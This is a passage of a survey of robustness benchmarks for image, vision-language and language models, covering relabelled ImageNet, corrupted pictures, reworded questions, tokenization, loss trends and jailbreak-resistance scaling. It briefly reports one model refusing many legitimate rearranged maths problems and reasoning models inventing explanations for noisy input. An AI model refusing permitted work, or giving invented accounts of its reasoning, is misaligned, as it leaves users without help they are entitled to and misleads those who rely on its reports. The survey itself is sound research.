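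The new scoring is more lenient, which explains part of the general rise in scores. An answer counts as right if it matches any of a photograph's labels, and every answer counts as right on the 4% of photographs that show none of the classes. EVA-02's score nevertheless did not rise. On photographs where the annotators had replaced the original label, it still gave the original about 60% of the time, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o, so it has apparently learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes. Models that depend less on ImageNet's labels reproduce fewer of these mistakes, and the original scoring penalises them for it.

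The new labels have their own weaknesses. The annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions while they worked, which may have influenced them, and they skipped most animal species that only experts can tell apart. In a second round, they reviewed pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, without seeing where each suggested label came from. In about half of the single-label cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

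ImageNet-C uses corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation photographs and keeps their original labels, including the wrong ones. Comparing GPT-4o with a fine-tuned classifier on ImageNet-C therefore partly measures which model better matches ImageNet's labelling conventions. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have less of this problem because people checked their images by hand.

The answer format can matter even more than the labels. A multimodal model writes text, which the researcher has to match to a class. Kisel and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using the original labels:

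- **A list of all 1,000 classes, with exact matching.** The model must copy a name from the list, and any other wording counts as an error. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.40% and GPT-4o 75.40%.
- **The same list, with flexible matching.** A text encoder assigns an answer that isn't on the list to the class with the closest meaning. LLaVA-OneVision rose to 52.66% and GPT-4o to 76.40%.
- **No list.** The model names the object freely, and the text encoder finds the closest class. LLaVA-OneVision rose to 62.00%, but GPT-4o fell to 70.92%.

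LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy thus varies by 18.6 points with no change to the model or the pictures, and no single format is best for every model. Multiple-choice questions with four options generally produce higher scores, but the scores depend on which wrong options are used. Replacing random wrong options with classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the correct one lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%. The number of pictures in a prompt and their order also affected the results. A difference of a few points between two multimodal models on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-C therefore means little unless both were tested in the same format.

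### Vision-language models on damaged pictures

People mostly use multimodal models to answer questions about pictures, such as charts or maps. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 types of corruption at five severities. The questions were chosen from a pool of 4,000, partly because three small models changed their answers when the picture was corrupted, so the results show how models fail but exaggerate how often they do.

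Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on clean pictures but lost the most under corruption, falling 11.5 points from 66.7%, while Falcon2 lost only 4.0 from 44.1%. An accurate model has more points to lose, as with the relative mCE, but Qwen2.5-VL also kept the smallest share of its accuracy, 83% compared with Falcon2's 91%. Even these shares are hard to compare, because guessing earns some points on a multiple-choice test, and a weak model that often guesses on clean pictures has little to lose by guessing on corrupted ones.

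The change in average accuracy also combines gains and losses. Over all models and corruptions, answers changed from right to wrong in 12.0% of cases and from wrong to right in 4.8%, for a net loss of 7.2 points. Sui and colleagues attribute most of the improvements to unstable predictions rather than to corruption making the picture clearer. Under stronger corruption, models moved further towards the right option on questions they had originally got wrong, but their answers to questions they had originally got right deteriorated even more. Blur did the most harm to answers that had been right, presumably because it removes small print and fine outlines.

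Small tests can easily miss such effects. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that two compressed models had both handled correctly. Each model then failed on three of them, although one is about 15 times larger than the other. Three failures per model are far too few to conclude that size makes no difference to how well a model handles blur.

The most robust model can also depend on the application. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to select suitable corruptions for six fields, including medical scans, factory inspection and satellite pictures, where the corruptions included simulated clouds. CLIP was the most robust of three models on average, but the original SigLIP did better in some of the specialised fields. ALIGN, a Google model, did worst,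 although it was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures and CLIP on 400 million. The three models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but ALIGN's larger web dataset was not enough to make it the most robust.

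## Robustness of language models to changed text, 2020 to 2026

Text, like images, can differ between training and use. A program trained to judge film reviews by professional critics may later receive reviews by ordinary viewers, and people misspell words, write in dialect and phrase the same question differently. In April 2020, a few months before *The Many Faces of Robustness*, another team led by Dan Hendrycks tested whether pretrained language models handle such changes better than older programs. The pretrained models did much better, but the team found no sign that larger models handle the changes better than smaller ones.

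### The 2020 study of pretrained transformers

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. They split datasets by topic or source, or paired two similar datasets, without altering the texts. Image researchers would call these natural shifts.

The seven datasets include short film reviews by critics (SST-2), long ones by viewers (IMDb), restaurant reviews sorted by cuisine, and product reviews sorted by product type. For the others, a model rates how similar two sentences are, answers questions about news articles, or decides whether one sentence follows from another.

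The thirteen models fall into three groups. The first contains the simplest model, which counts words and ignores their order. Models in the second group represent each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and combine the embeddings by averaging, with a convolutional network, or with an LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word. The third group consists of pretrained transformers, including two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa (BERT's design with more pretraining text) and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT).

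The table gives scores on familiar text, then on shifted text. The first two rows are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in percent.

| Training text, then test text | LSTM | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions, video captions | 75.7, 38.3 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
| Headlines, news sentences | 66.2, −1.9 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
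| Critics' reviews, viewers' reviews | 87.5, 78.0 | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| Viewers' reviews, critics' reviews | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |

The LSTM lost far more accuracy than the transformers in every row. It was only two points less accurate than the smaller BERT on viewers' reviews, but 24 points less accurate on critics' reviews. Some shifts hardly affected the transformers. The smaller BERT, trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 81.4% on telephone conversations and 82.3% on letters.

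The larger BERT lost at least as much accuracy as the smaller one in all four rows, though it was more accurate on the shifted text in three of them. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that size does not narrow the gap in language, "unlike in computer vision". The contrast with images is weaker than this suggests, because size had reduced degradation on ImageNet-C only within certain families of networks, and larger networks stayed close to the trend on ImageNetV2.

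The two fields differed more clearly on pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K had lowered a ResNet-50's error on renditions by only 1.1 points, but in the language study pretraining made the largest difference. One likely reason is that the text used to pretrain language models covers many topics and styles, while ImageNet-21K mostly adds more photographs. RoBERTa's lead over the larger BERT also suggests that the data mattered. The amount of data alone cannot explain the difference, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the weaker GloVe embeddings on about 840 billion. But GloVe pretrains only the representations of single words, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either.

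Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that distillation, the method used to make DistilBERT, can reduce robustness. Their reading-comprehension results only weakly support this. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when it moved from CNN articles to Daily Mail articles, while the smaller BERT lost 6.6. In the opposite direction, DistilBERT gained 7.2 points and BERT gained 3.6. The Daily Mail questions are evidently harder, and both models lost an average of 1.5 points across the two directions.

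A separate experiment tested whether models are less confident about unfamiliar text. The team trained models on critics' reviews and set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of texts from other sources, such as newsgroup posts. At that threshold, an LSTM wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary reviews, and the smaller BERT flagged 33%.

### Does size help with reworded questions?

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared much larger models in *FLUKE*. They had GPT-4o make small changes to existing test questions, such as misspelling a word, switching from active to passive voice or adding "not". People then checked whether each changed question still had a clear answer and whether that answer had changed. Each kind of change has about 100 examples per task.

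Let $o_i$ be 1 if a model answers question $i$ correctly in its original form and 0 otherwise, and let $m_i$ be the same for the changed form. The score is the percentage of questions on which the two differ:

$$U=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-o_i|.$$

Suppose a change to the text of a 100-question test makes a model miss six questions it had answered correctly and correctly answer four it had missed. Accuracy falls by two points, but $U$ is 10%. A model whose answers vary from run to run would have a $U$ above zero even if the text stayed the same.

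The table shows $U$ for three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, on school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K.

| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Active to passive | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Singaporean English | 10% | 6% | 6% |
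| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The largest model scored slightly worse than the middle one on average, but each problem counts for a full percentage point, so chance could explain differences of a few points. $U$ also doesn't adjust for ordinary ability. A weak model solves many problems only narrowly, and any disturbance can make it fail them, so the 70-billion-parameter model's greater ability at mathematics may explain part of the fall from 10% to 2%.

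Negation usually changes the correct answer, unlike the other changes, so a robust model has to act on a "not" even though it should ignore a misspelling. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that models had memorised the original problems. Within the Llama family, increasing model size has not fixed this, but newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better. GPT-5 scored 7% and DeepSeek R1 9%, compared with 15% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (lower is better).

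On average, fluent rewording exposed more failures than damaged text did. When models had to decide whom a pronoun refers to, switching from active to passive voice changed 26.2% of outcomes across eight models, while spelling errors changed 5.5%. The pattern varies by task, though, and capital letters mattered far more when models had to find names in a text.

### Bangla news and the two kinds of transformer

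BERT and Llama differ in architecture as well as size. BERT is an encoder, which computes a representation of a text that a small added layer can classify, while Llama is a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared how well both kinds of model find events such as disasters in Bangla news. They trained the models on clean newspaper text and tested them on clean text, automatic transcripts of television news and text with simulated typing errors. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed events and false alarms.

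| Model | Type | Clean text | Noisy text, average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT, smaller | Encoder | 67.4 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| BanglaBERT, larger | Encoder | 68.9 | 54.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-R, smaller | Encoder | 67.4 | 57.0 | 10.4 |
| XLM-R, larger | Encoder | 70.6 | 59.2 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Decoder | 52.3 | 47.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Decoder | 60.6 | 56.6 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Decoder | 54.6 | 48.2 | 6.4 |
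| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Decoder | 57.6 | 54.9 | 2.7 |

The larger encoders lost slightly more than the smaller ones, as in 2020, while the larger decoders lost less. Sijan and colleagues conclude that size makes decoders more robust, but their other results weaken this conclusion. The prompts for the decoders in the table defined each type of event. Without the definitions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 6.9 points and the 1-billion-parameter one only 4.9.

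Comparing models by their drop in score also favours those that scored lower on clean text. The larger XLM-R's score dropped four times as much as that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but it was still four points higher on noisy text. An editor choosing a model for noisy transcripts would care more about that score than about the drop.

### Unusual tokenization

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. The tokenizer always follows the same rules, but the same text could be cut in other ways. The word "time" could be one token, two tokens ("ti" and "me"), or four single letters. Training uses almost only the standard cut. Other cuts can occur when developers replace or shorten a tokenizer's vocabulary after training.

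Earlier research had found that changing how text is split into tokens hardly matters in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages and on six tasks. They compared the standard split with random valid splits and with splitting the text into single characters.

| Model | Average standard score | Relative drop, random cuts | Relative drop, single characters |
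|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama and Qwen have the same number of parameters and almost the same standard score, so neither size nor accuracy can explain why Llama's score fell about twice as much when the text was changed. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces, and comparatively little in English. A developer who tested only in English would therefore overestimate robustness in other languages.

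The closest image result comes from ImageNet-C, where file compression that people can hardly see changed the measured benefit of noise training. In the text case, not even a letter changes. Ghosh and Jyothi used a remedy similar to those used for images. They fine-tuned models on text split in several ways, which made the models less sensitive to how text is split, and training on English alone helped in other languages too.

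### What training on corrupted text gains and costs

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a very small transformer, with four million parameters, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested it on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. The model was trained only on clean sequences, but it still got half of its answers right when 40% of the positions were corrupted.

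Further training on sequences with half of the positions corrupted raised this tolerance from 40% to 90% and lowered accuracy on clean sequences only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Heavier corruption in training gave worse results on both measures. At 70%, tolerance improved less and clean accuracy fell to 92.2%. At 90%, clean accuracy fell to 60.0%. Rusak and colleagues had similarly kept half of every batch clean when they trained image classifiers on noise.

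These figures will not transfer to ordinary prose. A sequence of 100 numbers that rises by two at each step is so repetitive that most of it can be removed without loss, whereas one missing word can make a question unanswerable. When Garg and Beck trained Llama-3-8B on corrupted text, robustness generally improved, but no single level of corruption was best. The gains were clearest for questions about a given passage and smaller for multiple-choice questions on science and common sense.

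They also looked for where in the network recovery happens. They copied internal signals from a run on a clean sequence into a run on its damaged copy and measured how much the right answer's score changed. In the first layer of the small model, copying at a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as copying at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at intact positions had the larger effect, so information about the damage had spread through the sequence. In five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, a simple classifier could use signals from the first layer to estimate the risk of failure before the model answered. The 10% of inputs it rated riskiest included 16% to 33% of all failures.

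The Bangla experiment also tests whether training on one kind of noise helps with another. Sijan and colleagues added television transcripts to the training text, but no simulated typing errors.

| Model | Transcripts, before and after | Typing errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT, larger | 58.3, 69.4 | 50.3, 52.4 |
| XLM-R, larger | 56.9, 69.3 | 61.4, 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55.2, 66.4 | 54.6, 61.6 |

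Both encoders gained 11 to 12 points on transcripts but only one or two on typing errors. Mintun and colleagues had found the same pattern in image augmentation. Llama gained seven points on typing errors, but it also gained seven on clean text, so typing errors still lowered its score by about three points. The added transcripts almost doubled the training set, which may explain the general improvement.

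### Frontier and reasoning models on noisy questions

The effect of corrupted text on strong models depends heavily on how severe the corruption is. In FLUKE, a misspelling changed the outcome on only 1% of mathematics problems for GPT-4o. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the model on 100 problems from the same dataset with heavier corruption, swapping letters at a severity of 0.1. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the clean problems from 42% to 90%, but it did not protect the model from the swapped letters, which lowered accuracy to 70%.

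Warning a weaker model about changes to the text can help it. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-30B, without its reasoning mode, on mathematics problems with character-level noise. The model answered about 44% correctly with no instruction about the noise, 68% with one, and 79% when the prompt also included an example. It evidently could recover much of the text but often did not do so without the instruction. Otmakhova and colleagues tried a similar warning on GPT-5 and found no consistent gain, possibly because their changes were small and left the model little to recover.

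Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rearranged problems from AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or mixed two problems together word by word. The prompt always explained the rearrangement, which a person could undo with pen and paper. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the rearranged problems. The five open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some rearrangements.

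This test measures more than robustness, because a model must decode a puzzle and then solve the problem within 32,000 tokens. An answer that exceeds that limit counts as wrong, as does a refusal, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have read the text. To remove the decoding step, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. The team attributes this to the model's earlier reasoning, which competes for its attention.

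*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that random documents in the prompt can sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models, even when nobody intends to mislead them. It also reports that a training reward for identifying useful information improved results with and without noise. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, reasoning models were less robust than other models in most scenarios. Their written reasoning often contained invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible.

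FLUKE's results for reasoning models are mixed as well. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had the lowest $U$ on mathematics, at 1.6% and 2.0%. But DeepSeek R1 had the highest $U$ on finding names in text, at 13.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT. Longer reasoning seems to help when the problem itself is difficult, and to help less, or even do harm, when a model should ignore part of the input.

### Loss-to-loss trends

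Unlike effective robustness for images, none of these tests compares a model's score with the score its general quality would predict. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) looked for a comparable trend in language models. Several of these researchers had earlier removed sketches and other renditions from CLIP's training data.

They measured loss instead of accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3, and 50% gives about 0.7. For test questions, they computed the loss on the correct answer only.

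Let $L_x$ be a model's loss on one dataset, such as general web text, and $L_y$ its loss on another, such as science questions. Across many models trained on the same data, the two follow a shifted power law:

$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y.$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach on the two datasets. $K$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $\kappa$ sets its bend. In an invented example with $E_x=1.5$, $E_y=2$, $K=0.8$ and $\kappa=1$, a model whose loss on web text falls from 3.5 to 2.5 has its loss on the questions fall from 3.6 to 2.8. If other training data gave $K=1.2$, a model with a loss of 2.5 on web text would have a loss of 3.2 on the questions.

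The team used more than 6,000 checkpoints (models saved at different points in training). They changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

| Factor changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large |
| Tokenizer | Minor |
| Architecture | Slight |
| Number of parameters | Negligible |
| Length of text processed at once | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Negligible |

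The result for architecture is striking because Llama is a transformer, while Mamba works very differently, carrying a running summary of the text forward. The next table shows losses for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile are public collections of text, and MMLU is a test of school and professional knowledge.

| Training data | Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of test tasks |
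|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 4.51 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture shifted the MMLU loss by at most 0.3, while changing the data shifted it by up to 3. FineWeb-Edu was best on MMLU, but C4 was slightly better on HellaSwag, so no dataset was best on every benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same for the web sources used to train CLIP.

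Larger models improve by moving along their curve, as larger CLIP models did along their trend line. The models the team trained have at most about 420 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the largest Llama 3.1. The team also included larger ready-made models and considers an effect at greater size unlikely, but did not test for one at the scale of current systems.

The curves also describe something less specific than robustness, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues had no pairs of tests like ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and instead compared general text with test questions. A smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee useful answers either. The law fitted a Mamba model well on a set of science questions, even though the model's accuracy on them never rose above chance.

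### Robustness scores and general ability

If better models do better under almost every change, a robustness benchmark may mainly measure how good a model is overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for many benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety. Its title refers to passing off general improvements as progress on safety. Two of its authors, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, helped build ImageNet-A.

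Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, in a table $B$ with one row per model. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighting $v$ of the tests along which the models differ most (the first principal component). Model $i$'s capability score is $(Bv)_i$.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by the safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

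For the 26 chat models, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the tests. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation hardly differs from another capability test. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
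|---|---|
| ANLI, questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, questions altered to fool BERT-type models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++, alterations aimed at newer models | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Two kinds of automated jailbreak | −42.8% and −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Computed attacks on ImageNet pictures | −41.8% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model carry out a request that it should refuse. Higher scores mean more failed attacks.)

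Scores on fixed tests that fooled older models now largely track general ability, but resistance to attacks aimed at the model being tested does not. Scores on AdvGLUE's unaltered questions already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so the alterations added little. Ren and colleagues write that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do.

CLIP's results on ImageNet-A contradict this. CLIP scored 77.1%, while a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy scored 2.7%. A correlation with capability depends on which models the researcher includes. The 97.9% apparently comes from a list of 63 adversarially trained networks, and a collection with more varied training data would probably give a lower figure.

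Another weakness is that the sample includes only 26 chat models, so correlations between about −39% and 39% are compatible with no relationship. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are in that range. The data therefore support the claim that resistance to jailbreaks does not rise with capability, but not the claim that it falls.

A method can also raise the score without much change in ability, even when the two are highly correlated across models. DeepAugment and AugMix, for example, greatly improved a ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures but hardly changed its clean accuracy. Researchers can detect such gains by holding the model fixed or subtracting the trend across models. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but argue that researchers stop using such controls over time. They cite corruption robustness, where early researchers proposed measures that control for capability, presumably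 including the relative mCE, but later work drifted away from them.

The correlation also does not show whether a benchmark is worth using. A hospital that needs software to cope with misspelled notes benefits from an improvement whatever its source. *Safetywashing* is about where safety researchers should spend their effort, and it favours problems that larger models will not solve anyway. It also concedes that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

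### Deliberate attacks and the effect of scale

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how model size affects robustness to deliberate attacks. They tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), mostly on simple classification tasks such as identifying spam email. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before it, which separates robustness from ordinary accuracy better than a raw score does.

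Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words. Size had looked more helpful in average-case tests, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama was steadier than the 8-billion-parameter one under every change in FLUKE.

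More computing power helped the attacker smoothly and predictably. The defender's main tool was adversarial training, for which larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attacker's computation $A$ needed for a fixed success rate against the defender's computation $D$. On logarithmic axes, the slope $s$ describes the relationship

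$$A\propto D^{s}.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size, so the attacker had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

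One task tested whether attacks could make Qwen2.5's chat versions answer harmful requests. On this task the larger models were consistently more robust, probably because the chat versions had received safety training. Ren and colleagues compared models from different developers and did not find that more capable models were more robust. Developers train their models to refuse in different ways, which could easily hide an effect of size that exists within one family.

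### Where the analogy with images fails

Of the findings from image benchmarks, the importance of training data has the clearest counterpart in language. The evidence includes a controlled experiment that, like the CLIP studies, changed the data and held the architecture fixed. Augmentation had limited reach in both fields, though the language evidence comes mainly from one study of Bangla. There is also a split between average-case and worst-case robustness in both fields.

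Effective robustness is much harder to define for language models, because it requires a test that matches the training data. ImageNet's validation pictures are such a test for models trained on ImageNet. Alibaba has not released the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5, and outsiders generally cannot tell what a leading commercial model was trained on. When Hendrycks's group tested classifiers on French shop fronts, they knew that every training picture came from North America, but nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that GPT-5's training data included misspelled questions or Singaporean English.

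GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model may have memorised some of its answers. If so, its score on the original problems is too high, and a drop on reworded ones reflects both a lack of robustness and the lost benefit of memorisation.

A program also can't safely alter text without someone checking that the correct answer is still the same. Slightly blurring a picture of a goldfish doesn't change its correct label, but adding "not" or changing one digit in a text can reverse the answer. Otmakhova and colleagues have only about 100 examples per change, partly because they needed people to confirm the right answers, while ImageNet-C has 50,000 pictures for each combination of corruption and severity.
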